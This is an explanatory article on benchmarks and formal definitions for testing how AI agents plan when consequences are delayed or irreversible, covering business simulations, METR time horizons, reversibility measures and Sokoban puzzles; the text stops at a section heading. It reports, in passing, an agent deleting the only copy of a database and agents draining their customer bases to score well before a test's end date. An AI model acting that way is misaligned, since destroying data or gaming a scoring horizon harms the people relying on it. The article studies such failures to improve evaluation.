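# Testing how AI agents plan when consequences are delayed or irreversible

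## What these tests measure that short, resettable tasks do not

An AI agent is a language model, with the software around it, that acts in an environment through tools. It reads a file or places an order, sees the result, and acts again. Most tests give an agent separate tasks, each with its own goal, and reset the environment between them. Newer tests keep one environment running for months of simulated time, so the effects of every decision carry forward. They measure whether an agent can give up a gain now to avoid a loss that comes later or can't be repaired, a skill that separate tasks rarely require.

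He, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *YC-Bench*, gave agents a simulated startup to run for one year, starting with $200,000 and eight employees. The company earns money only by accepting contracts and finishing them before a deadline. About a third of the clients are adversarial, but they are unlabeled. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts a contract, the simulator at least triples the work, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs the company 35% of the advertised fee and lowers the standing it needs to win better contracts. Salaries are still due every month, and the run ends in bankruptcy if funds drop below zero.

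Agents built on the model Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in two of their three runs. In one of those two, the agent accepted a contract in March and neither finished nor cancelled it for 81 days, until the money ran out. The agent understood its situation well enough to write in its notes that one month of cash remained and to name a client to avoid. But with six days of cash left, it accepted a contract from a different client, for whom it had never completed a job successfully. The March contract may not have caused the bankruptcy by itself, but an evaluator who ended the test on the day the agent accepted it would have seen only a valid command and a decent fee.

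### The parts of a sequential test

The vocabulary for describing such a test comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems learn from rewards.

| Term | Meaning | In the startup simulation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything that is true of the environment at one moment | Funds, open contracts, staff skills, each client's trust, which clients are adversarial |
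| Action | Something the agent can do | Accept or cancel a contract, assign staff, advance the clock |
| Observation | What the agent sees | A summary of funds, payroll and recent events, and more on request |
| Hidden state | The part of the state that no observation shows directly | Which clients are adversarial |
| Reward | A number that the environment attaches to each step | The change in company funds |
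| Horizon | The number of decisions, or the span of simulated time, over which the evaluator judges a run | One year |

Together these parts make up a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the whole state. The agent therefore needs memory, because it can identify adversarial clients from a record of past contracts but not from a single observation. YC-Bench deletes all but the last 20 turns of the agent's conversation, so anything older survives only if the agent wrote it in a notepad.

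Since the reward in YC-Bench is the change in funds, the rewards of a run add up to something familiar:

final funds = starting funds + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s is the state at each turn, a is the agent's action in that state, R is the resulting change in funds, and T is the last turn. Each action determines the term for its own turn and changes the state on which all later terms depend. A choice is myopic if it looks best judged by its own turn's term but leads to a lower total than some available alternative. Accepting an adversarial contract moves no money on the day, so the loss it causes appears only in later terms.

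### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of telling which earlier action produced a later result. If the company misses a deadline in June, there are at least three possible causes: the client may have been adversarial, the agent may have assigned employees who were too slow, or it may have spread good employees over several contracts at once, which divides their output. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and an agent that picks the wrong one can drop an honest client and keep overloading its staff.

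The strongest agents in YC-Bench compared the amount of work in a contract before and after accepting it, noticed the jump, and wrote a rule in their notes against working with that client. An agent can check for the other two causes before it assigns anyone, by looking up the work required and each employee's speed.

The difficulty of credit assignment depends largely on how long an effect takes to appear and what else changes in the meantime. He et al. contrast their own benchmark with Vending-Bench, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's earlier simulation of a vending-machine business, where an agent that sets a bad price sees sales drop the next day. He et al. were introducing a rival benchmark, but their point about prices is sound. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is at the other extreme, with a startup simulation designed to run for 500 days. The agent pays for advertising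 or research immediately, but any revenue follows weeks later. Meanwhile, competitors improve their products, the economy shifts, and a quality failure with one group of customers damages the company's reputation with neighbouring groups, so a fall in subscriptions could have any of several causes.

Chen and colleagues measured fairly directly whether an agent understands such delays. Each simulated week they asked it to forecast its cash four weeks ahead, then compared the forecast with what happened. In the first four weeks, agents built on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than those built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, and the Claude agents also ended with far more money. A comparison of five models cannot show that better forecasting caused the better results, but the forecasts do measure an agent's understanding of delays, which the closing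 balance leaves out.

### Delay and irreversibility are separate difficulties

When an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, the loss is complete and irreversible but not delayed, since it is visible within a second. Checking for a backup before running the command would have helped the agent much more than skill at long-range forecasting.

Delay without irreversibility appears in YC-Bench whenever the company is earning enough. An agent built on Gemini 3 Flash accepted twelve adversarial contracts in the course of a run, and every one of them failed. Yet the model went bankrupt in none of its three runs, because it completed enough ordinary contracts to absorb the losses. Each mistake came to light only after the agent had committed itself, and each left the company able to carry on and choose better next time. (It did not choose better, and its earnings stayed well below those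 of the leading models.)

When a company with six days of cash is offered the same kind of contract, the agent running it faces both delay and irreversibility. By the time the deadline passes and the agent could learn something about the client, the company may have gone out of business, leaving the agent no chance to use what it learned.

How an agent should plan depends on whether its mistakes can be repaired. If they can, trial and error is reasonable, and the agent can accept a contract, record the outcome, and drop the client if the work grows too much. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 did roughly this and had flagged the adversarial clients by about their 25th turn. If a mistake would be final, the agent can't experiment, so it has to reason from indirect signs or keep enough in reserve to survive being wrong. An evaluator who sees only a bankruptcy can't tell whether the agent failed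 to foresee the effect or knowingly took the risk.

Whether a loss counts as repairable also depends on what is measured. Gemini's company survived, but it could not recover the weeks it spent on doomed contracts. The next section gives formal definitions.

### What a reset hides

Three well-known benchmarks use short, resettable tasks. SWE-bench gives an agent a real issue from a software project on GitHub and runs tests on the resulting patch. In WebArena, the agent has to complete a workflow on a website. In tau-bench, it serves a customer in dialogue while following a company's policy. According to Chen and colleagues, these tasks share a clear goal, a short stretch of action, and quick feedback. The benchmarks are episodic, meaning that each task ends when the agent meets or misses its goal, and the next begins from a fresh environment.

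The reset removes whatever the agent left behind. If a patch passes the tests but makes the code harder to change, the agent's later tasks are no harder, because the next one starts from a clean copy of another project. In a company, the same agent would have to work on that code again. The reset also undoes any damage, which an agent in real use would have to recover from itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed work on agents up to August 2026 and concluded that evidence on verification, recovery and governance remains external to the agents, incomplete, or limited to settings that the evaluator can reset.

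A pass rate doesn't show how serious an agent's failures are. Consider two hypothetical agents that each complete 90% of their tasks. The first agent's failures are all harmless, but one in twenty of the second agent's failures is ruinous, or one task in 200. An episodic benchmark gives both agents the same score. In a world that persists, if each task carries the same independent risk, the second agent's chance of getting through 300 tasks without ruin is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%.

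Repeating a short task measures how consistent an agent is, but it shows little about how one failure makes the next more likely, because every trial begins from the same clean start. Zhu and Cai point to the finding from tau-bench that a system that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it has to succeed on every repeated trial. A single pass rate conceals this inconsistency.

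Episodic benchmarks do have real advantages, which people who build simulated companies tend to pass over quickly. Their goals are clear enough that a score is meaningful by itself. In the original WebArena study, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks and humans completed 78.24%, a gap that can be understood without any theory of business, though the figures are now historical. Failures are also easier to diagnose, because a person can read the short log of a failed task, whereas explaining a bankruptcy on day 190 means untangling six months of connected decisions.

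The number of trials also differs. For its measurements of long software tasks, described below, the evaluation group METR runs an agent six times on each task, around 1,000 runs in all. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and the best run of Claude Opus 4.8 cost $348 in fees to the model's provider. In YC-Bench, a run cost $86 on average with Claude Opus 4.6 and under $8 with the open model GLM-5. Three runs per model are weak evidence for ranking two models when results vary as much as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished one run of CEO-Bench with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two at around day 190.

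Persistent tests also combine many skills into one score. Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation to 50 days and found that no model they tested finished above its starting balance. They take this as a sign that current models are weak even at coordinating decisions toward a short-term goal. But costs in this simulation come before revenue, so 50 days may be too short for much of the spending to pay back. Either way, a poor balance on day 500 is not in itself evidence of poor long-range planning.

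### Do "continuing" tests continue?

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of online shops, divides benchmarks into episodic and continuing tasks, a distinction taken from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. In the paper's account, episodic benchmarks set a goal and score its completion. A continuing task has "no terminal state", so nothing the agent achieves ends it, and the score is the total accumulated during the run. The paper classes E-Commerce Bench as continuing, along with YC-Bench and Vending-Bench.

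All of these tests are long but still episodic in the textbook sense, so the description does not fit them. A run of E-Commerce Bench covers 365 simulated days and is capped at 4,000 turns, and it ends early if the agent goes three turns without using a tool. Fan and colleagues run it five times for each of 18 models, starting from the same opening stake each time, and they call these runs "episodes". YC-Bench stops after a year and CEO-Bench after 500 days.

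The test's end date affects how agents behave. An agent that knows when it will be scored should stop investing some time before then, because the returns would arrive too late to count. In CEO-Bench, the best run of GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420 and still finished with the second-highest balance of any model. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched from pursuing growth to extracting cash, and it lost all its customers midway through its best run but still ended above the starting balance. These results are respectable under the rules of the test, but they would be poor for a company that had to keep operating after day 500.

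It is more useful to classify tests by whether early decisions limit later ones within a run. This criterion groups a one-minute, ten-move puzzle that has a dead end, a state from which success is no longer possible, with the year-long simulations, but it excludes a year-long simulation in which the agent could undo any mistake the next morning. Benchmarks in which one world carries the effects of every decision forward for the whole run are better called "persistent" than "continuing", because "persistent" doesn't imply that the run never ends. Consequences in a persistent world aren't necessarily delayed, either. The vending-machine agent that sets the wrong price works in a persistent world and gets its feedback overnight.

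### Task length is not delay

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how AI agents handle long tasks, is easily mistaken for a measure of long-range planning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

The calculation, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets it out, begins with people. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success p for a task that takes a human time t:

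p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The fit gives the constants a and b, and the horizon is the value of t where the curve crosses 50%, which happens when a = b·log t. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks in units of human labour. METR says explicitly that it is not how long an agent can act autonomously, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

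METR's long tasks do involve steps that depend on earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. But the agent can usually see quickly whether a fix worked, and it can undo a bad one. Eight hours of rewriting code under version control can be almost entirely undone, whereas an agent can do lasting damage in a minute by accepting a ruinous contract.

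METR has acknowledged this limit from the beginning. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that very few are punishing and few require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently. Success on hard, self-contained software tasks is worth knowing about, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing about the automation of work from the benchmark. But a test of delayed or irreversible consequences does need tasks that are punishing and that require efficient use of a limited resource. Zhu and Cai put the limit more usefully when they note that human completion time is a proxy for a task's complexity and does not measure how long an agent can safely be left unattended.

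Human completion time is an uneven measure even of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend in horizons is more reliable than any single model's figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

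METR's position has shifted as models reached the top of its suite. In May 2026 it added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) states METR's current view that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models do worse where the work calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

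That extends the suite toward work whose quality is hard to check, a difficulty separate from delay and irreversibility. A researcher can score a proposed evaluation as soon as the model produces it, and a useless proposal does not harm the next one.

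## Defining irreversibility and delay in measurable terms

An evaluator can measure how irreversible an action is in at least three ways. They can check whether the agent can return to the earlier state, how much time or other resources returning would take, or how much worse the best attainable outcome has become. These measures often give different results. For example, breaking eggs to make an omelette is irreversible by the first measure, but not by the third if the cook wanted an omelette, because the best attainable outcome is no worse than before.

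### Getting back to the old state

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. The maximum selects the best policy for getting there. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes slow returns count for less. With γ = 0.99, a guaranteed return in ten steps gives R = 0.90. With γ = 1, speed doesn't matter, and R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. An action that takes the environment from s to s′ is irreversible in the strict sense if R(s′; s) = 0.

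This test is too strict for a simulated business. If the date is part of the state, an agent can never return to an earlier state, so even doing nothing counts as irreversible. The evaluator has to choose which parts of the state an agent must be able to restore for an action to count as reversible, and report that choice with the result.

Strict reachability also doesn't measure the size of the damage, since breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both make the starting state unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take a short route that pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or a slightly longer one that pushes it sideways. After the sideways push, the agent can push the box back but ends up standing in a different place, so neither route allows an exact return to the start.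 A penalty of 1 − R is therefore at its maximum for both routes, and agents trained with that penalty took the short one.

Their remedy, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

d(c; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here c is the current state and b is a baseline, such as the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing. The sum is over all states s, and |S| is the number of states. Pushing a box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it receives a larger penalty than pushing the box sideways. Agents trained with this penalty took the longer route and performed almost optimally.

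The baseline must be chosen carefully in any world that changes by itself. In another of their grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Agents penalised for departures from the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state would be lost once the customer ate it. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the agent removes that incentive. A simulated market with active competitors needs the same baseline, or the evaluator will penalise the agent for changes it did not cause.

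Relative reachability suits small environments where a program can list every state. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical for anything much larger than a grid world. It also gives every state equal weight unless someone supplies weights. Plain reachability is still useful for files and databases, where an evaluator can compare the original contents with the contents after an attempted undo.

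### What it costs to undo an action

An action can be reversible but still costly to undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) treats the cost of undoing an action as a budget and illustrates this with a shopping agent. Every step costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. If the agent adds an item to the cart, it can always return to its previous state at a cost of 1.

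Placing an order is harder to undo. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent cancels, searches again and puts the item back in the cart, at a cost of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return it first, and the total cost is 12. Canonaco and colleagues call 12 the best-case cost, meaning the lowest-cost successful way back from the least favourable outcome. The worst-case cost has no upper limit because the product may repeatedly become unavailable just as the agent adds it to the cart, sending the agent back to searching each time.

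Their model contains no probabilities, so it has no expected cost, but the designer of a simulation knows the probabilities and can calculate one. If adding the item succeeded half the time, the search would take an average of two attempts costing 2 each, and the expected cost of undoing a shipped order would be 10 + 4 = 14.

This definition is most useful for deciding when an agent may act without permission. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that the agent act alone when the worst-case cost is small and ask a human otherwise. But the cost of undoing an action doesn't show whether undoing it is worthwhile. For example, a customer who returns an unwanted coat doesn't want it back in the cart.

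### How much value is lost

The third definition measures the damage directly:

loss = V*(s) − V*(s′)

The state before the action is s and the state after it is s′. The value V*(s) is the expected final result, such as a company's closing balance, if every decision from s onward is the best one available. The value includes money already in the bank.

V*(s′) already includes the best possible recovery. If the agent can undo a mistake without giving up any reward or time, the loss is zero. If undoing it means giving up c in reward but restores everything that matters, including time, the loss is at most c, because the agent can still choose to undo it. The loss may be less than c if the agent does better by continuing from the new state.

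When chance affects what happens next, the evaluator should average over the possible results and use V*(s) − E[V*(s′)], so that bad luck isn't counted as a bad decision. The evaluator must also decide how much the imaginary best player knows. In YC-Bench, a player who could see which clients are adversarial would never accept their contracts, but a player who sees only what the agent sees might reasonably accept one. The evaluator should measure damage against the all-knowing player, but it is fairer to judge the decision against the limited one.

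An action can be irreversible yet harmless under this definition. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee. Nobody can separate the two again, but V* hasn't fallen for someone who likes cream. The paper therefore calls an environment irrecoverable only if the parts in which an agent can get stuck differ in the best long-run average reward they offer. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) had already relaxed reversibility in a similar way for automated planning. It shows that an action cannot lead into a dead end if a later action can restore everything the first one removed, even if it leaves something extra behind.

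The reverse also happens: a startup in YC-Bench can rebuild its bank balance after a doomed contract, but the lost weeks still lower V*.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a state a "trap" if, after entering it, the agent's shortfall against the best policy grows in proportion to time. An agent with no prior knowledge can't be sure of avoiding traps, so a test of irreversible choices is fair only if the agent can get some warning from its instructions, observations or general knowledge.

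Loss of value is the best definition for scoring decisions, and the hardest to apply. An evaluator can calculate V* exactly in a small environment but has to estimate it in a large one, for example by replaying runs from saved states.

### Classes of action

Nobody can calculate V* for most real tools, so researchers sort actions into classes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. Its irreversibility cost principle gives the penalty for each class when a user changes the instructions midway and an action already taken conflicts with them.

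| Class | Example | Price of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (the paper's "idempotent") | Reading a file | None |
| Exactly undoable | Creating a file | The cost of the inverse action, usually small |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket that carries a cancellation fee | A compensation cost that no later planning can avoid |
| Beyond compensation | Deleting unique data without a backup | The agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions |

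The principle follows directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice because a better model can avoid the last two losses only before it acts.

Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that fall in the first two classes. They infer that a task with a low ratio exposes the agent to more unavoidable costs. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. A task with nine reading tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9 whether the agent makes one payment or fifty.

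The classes help an agent recover efficiently. Zhai and colleagues ran an agent built on DeepSeek-V3 through simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks, then changed the instructions to contradict a compensable action the agent had already taken. Going back only to the earliest conflict discarded 0.78 earlier actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Result quality was similar, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. But the simulated tools came with class labels, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could label real tools correctly.

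Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, took up that problem. They use five classes, R0 to R4, and insert "hard to recover" between compensable and irreversible. It covers cases where recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. They are also stricter about exact restoration, for which they set three requirements:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
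- The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's intervention.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The third requirement leads to a disagreement about email. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent message as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, because a correction can't make the recipient forget it. The first view seems right for a wrong meeting time and the second for a leaked password, so the classification depends on the message's content as well as the tool.

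Reversibility also depends on later events. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent created a database table and another user then added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original condition, so the undo passed the reachability test, but it also destroyed the other user's work.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools and labelled 115 of them irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels and 67 were more severe. The paper states that this was not an independent check, but the mismatch is large enough that an evaluator should publish the assumptions behind each label.

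*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1 for each step of an undo sequence, and gives the whole sequence the lowest of these scores. It makes sense that one impossible step gives the sequence a score of zero. But a sequence with ten steps that each lose a little scores no worse than a sequence with one such step, whereas costs in the shopping example add up. For a long run with many small losses, the sum of the losses is more informative.

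### Two kinds of delay

The result of an action and the evidence about it can arrive at different times, so delay needs two definitions.

Payoff delay is the time until an action's advantage or disadvantage shows up in the rewards. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) measures it as the number of steps before the best action starts to do better than a worse one. This number depends on the agent's later decisions as well as on the action. In one of the paper's examples, the delay is two or three steps, depending on which of two equally good policies the agent follows afterwards.

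Information delay is the time until any observation helps to tell a good action from a bad one. It is the smallest k for which

P(o₁, …, o_k | good action) ≠ P(o₁, …, o_k | bad action)

where o₁ to o_k are the first k observations available after the action and P is their probability. In a noisy environment the first difference may be too slight to act on. An evaluator can then use a stricter version, such as the time until an ideal observer would be 95% sure.

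Payoff delay and information delay can differ widely. An adversarial contract in YC-Bench has a long payoff delay, because the penalty comes only at the deadline, but an information delay of about one turn, because the agent can see the added work as soon as it looks. An agent that keeps accepting such contracts may therefore be failing to check for added work rather than failing to look ahead.

The most important thing about a delay is whether the agent learns of a mistake before it loses the easiest way to undo it. Suppose the shopping agent orders a coat in the wrong size. If the order confirmation shows the size, an agent that reads it can cancel before the coat ships. If the mistake becomes apparent only when the customer opens the parcel, the agent has to arrange a return. Careful monitoring is enough in the first case, but in the second the agent needs to check the size before ordering.

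Delay also makes irreversibility harder to measure. Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break two steps later. Immediately after the action the vase is intact, so comparing states at that moment misses the damage. They therefore simulate and compare two futures in which the agent stands idle, one with the vase on the belt and one without. V*, by contrast, barely falls as long as the agent can easily lift the vase off again. Most of the loss appears at the step where the agent misses its last chance to remove the vase, which may be well after the original mistake and before anything breaks.

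### Why waiting has value

If an action is irreversible and more information is coming, an agent can gain by postponing it. Arrow and Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for the choice between preserving and developing land. Someone who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but developing it this year settles its use for both years.

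The extra value of being able to decide later is known as quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that simplifies to

quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D is the future benefit of developing and P the future benefit of preserving, both uncertain today. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the true benefits and then picks the larger. The second is the average result for someone who picks the option with the higher average benefit today and sticks to it. The first term is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal when the same choice would be best whatever the true benefits turn out to be. This holds without any dislike of risk, so an agent that cares only about average results should still sometimes wait.

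Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the corresponding theory for business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) considers a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. The usual rule of investing whenever the expected return exceeds the cost is therefore wrong here.

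Waiting is not always the better choice. If Pindyck's factory cost less than $642, the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of seeing the new price, and the firm should build at once. A competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm can also make delay too expensive. Delay must also bring information to be worthwhile. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn as joint requirements.

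### A matched pair of decisions

These ideas lead to a simple test. A project costs 100 and pays either 160 or 60 with equal probability. The agent can buy now, or pay 5 to wait a month, learn the payoff, and then decide. The purchase is final in one version, while in another the agent can resell the project for 100 after learning the payoff. A third version, explained below, serves as a control.

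| Version | Value of buying now | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final purchase | ½ × 160 + ½ × 60 − 100 = 10 | ½ × (160 − 100) + ½ × 0 − 5 = 25 | Wait |
| Resale at 100 | ½ × 160 + ½ × 100 − 100 = 30 | 25 | Buy now |
| Control: final purchase, no news | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Buy now |

When the purchase is final, buying now lowers the best attainable result from 25 to 10, a loss of 15. The quasi-option value is 20, because choosing after the news is worth 30 on average and choosing without it is worth 10, and the fee for waiting takes away 5. (Fisher argues that his measure and Dixit and Pindyck's are equivalent. Here they agree only if waiting is free, since Dixit and Pindyck's counts the fee and gives 15.)

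Allowing resale reverses the best choice, even though the project's price, payoffs and probabilities stay the same. An agent that always buys or always waits gets only one version right. To reliably get both right across many pairs with different numbers, an agent has to respond to whether it can undo the purchase.

The agent might still wait for the wrong reason. The word "final" could make it cautious, or it might dislike the possibility of losing 40. To separate these explanations from an understanding of why waiting helps, the control keeps the purchase final and just as risky, but the month brings no news, so waiting only costs money. An agent that also waits here is avoiding commitment in general.

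The evaluator can also vary the resale price to see how precisely the agent weighs the cost of undoing the purchase. At any resale price r between 60 and 100, buying now is worth ½ × 160 + ½ × r − 100, which equals the value of waiting when r is 90. At that price the agent has an even chance of losing 10 on the resale, so its expected loss is 5, the same amount it would pay to wait. An agent that maximises its average result should buy now if r is above 90 and wait if r is below 90.

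## Small environments where the best decision is known

In an environment with a few thousand states, a program can work out the best action in every one. An evaluator can then compare each of the agent's choices with the best action and find the exact step at which the agent lost, which nobody can do in a simulated company.

The program works backwards from the states that count as success. It marks every state from which one action leads to success, then every state one action further back, and continues until it finds no more. Any other unmarked state is a dead end.

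### A box in the corner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner never moves again. In the position below, P is the player, A and B are boxes, x marks a target, # is wall and a dot is empty floor.

```
#########
#.AP.x..#
#x....B.#
#.......#
#########
```

The player can solve this in 18 moves: four to walk around box A, three to push it right onto the target in the top row, six to walk around box B, and five to push B left onto the other target.

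If the player instead starts by moving left, this pushes A into the top-left corner and makes the puzzle impossible to solve. The move is legal and looks like progress, because A was two squares from the nearest target and is now one square away. The player can then make eleven more sensible moves, walking around B and pushing it onto the left-hand target. The game doesn't indicate that the puzzle can no longer be solved, so an agent may keep walking until it runs out of moves.

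The room has 21 squares, which allows 3,990 arrangements of two identical boxes and a player, few enough for a program to check them all. If solving the puzzle is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, V* drops from 1 to 0 on the first move. Nothing in the position is hidden, so a lack of information can't explain the mistake.

A rule against pushing boxes into corners would not be enough to solve the puzzle. If the player delivers B first, B and A together seal off the top-left square, the only place from which the player could push A to the right. Neither box is in a corner, but the position is a dead end, and the backward calculation finds it just as easily. For bigger rooms with more boxes, checking every arrangement becomes impractical, so test designers use specialised solvers.

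### Earlier designs

Researchers built environments like this for reinforcement learning well before testing language models on them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Jan Leike and colleagues, 2017) includes the room that Krakovna and colleagues later used to test relative reachability, in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent's reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly. A separate score, which the agent never sees, deducts points if the box ends up where it can't be moved back. Unlike in Sokoban, where a stuck box keeps the agent from reaching its own goal, the agent here can succeed at its task and still do irreversible damage that nobody told it to avoid.

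*SafeLife* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, moved the same question to larger, randomly generated grids based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. It varies the layout, the task and how much the surroundings change by themselves. It measures damage as the difference between the final grid and the grid that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

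*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (bsuite), which Ian Osband and colleagues released in 2019, includes an umbrella task that isolates the effect of delay. The agent sees a weather forecast, decides whether to take an umbrella, and learns only at the end whether it chose well. Until then it receives random rewards, and none of its later actions matter. One version varies the number of steps before the result, and another varies the number of irrelevant observations, so an evaluator can tell whether an agent struggles with delay or distraction. The test suits agents that learn from scratch over many attempts better than it suits language models, which already know what umbrellas are for.

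### Language models on Sokoban

A language model can fail at Sokoban by proposing an illegal move, by losing track of the board during a long plan, or by making a legal move into a dead end. Only the last is a failure to foresee an irreversible consequence, but most published scores count all three together.

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, measured how often a model's plans were legal, meaning they obeyed every rule, and how often they solved the puzzle. They tested DeepSeek V3 on 100 puzzles with one movable box. With instructions alone, 1% of its plans were legal and none solved the puzzle. They then ran the model on 60 practice puzzles, found early mistakes in each plan, and added the correct answers for those steps to the prompt. Legal plans rose to 46% and solutions to 20%. The other 26% of plans were legal but didn't reach the goal,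 perhaps because some hit a dead end and others stopped too early.

Kumar and Cohen also measured the share of legal plans that entered an unsolvable state, which fell from 50% to 10% as they added corrections. Evaluators would want this measure most, but the paper reports it for a version of the task that it elsewhere describes as having no pushable boxes, so it is unclear what counted as an unsolvable state.

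Length can cause failure without any dead ends. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with a single box between the player and the target. The player only has to push forward the right number of times. The reasoning models they tested, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, became unreliable when the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues blame miscounting. If a model loses count with probability p at each step, it completes a corridor of length ℓ with probability

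(1 − p)^ℓ

If the chance of an error at each step, p, is 2%, the chance of finishing without one is 60% for 25 steps and 13% for 100. The paper describes the result as a possible fundamental limit on planning ahead. But miscounting identical squares seems a different weakness from choosing badly between two moves, and an agent that sees the board after every move would hardly need to count.

Stronger models have also produced much longer plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write complete plans without tools and checked each one with a validation program. The tasks covered eight types of planning problem, and several valid plans had more than 200 steps. On 45 new Sokoban puzzles, GPT-4.1 solved none, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15. The best of three conventional planning programs, with 30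 minutes per puzzle, solved 22. This is rapid progress, though a count of solved puzzles doesn't show how many of the failures were dead ends.

*PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with the sliding puzzle, where the player moves tiles into a gap and can always move them back. An agent that commits to several moves at once can make a Sokoban puzzle permanently unsolvable, but in a sliding puzzle it only wastes moves. The two puzzles differ in other ways too, so an evaluator could get a cleaner comparison by testing agents on ordinary Sokoban and on a version where the player can also pull boxes. The room and the boxes would stay the same, but the player could exactly undo every push.

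### Cooking time as part of the state

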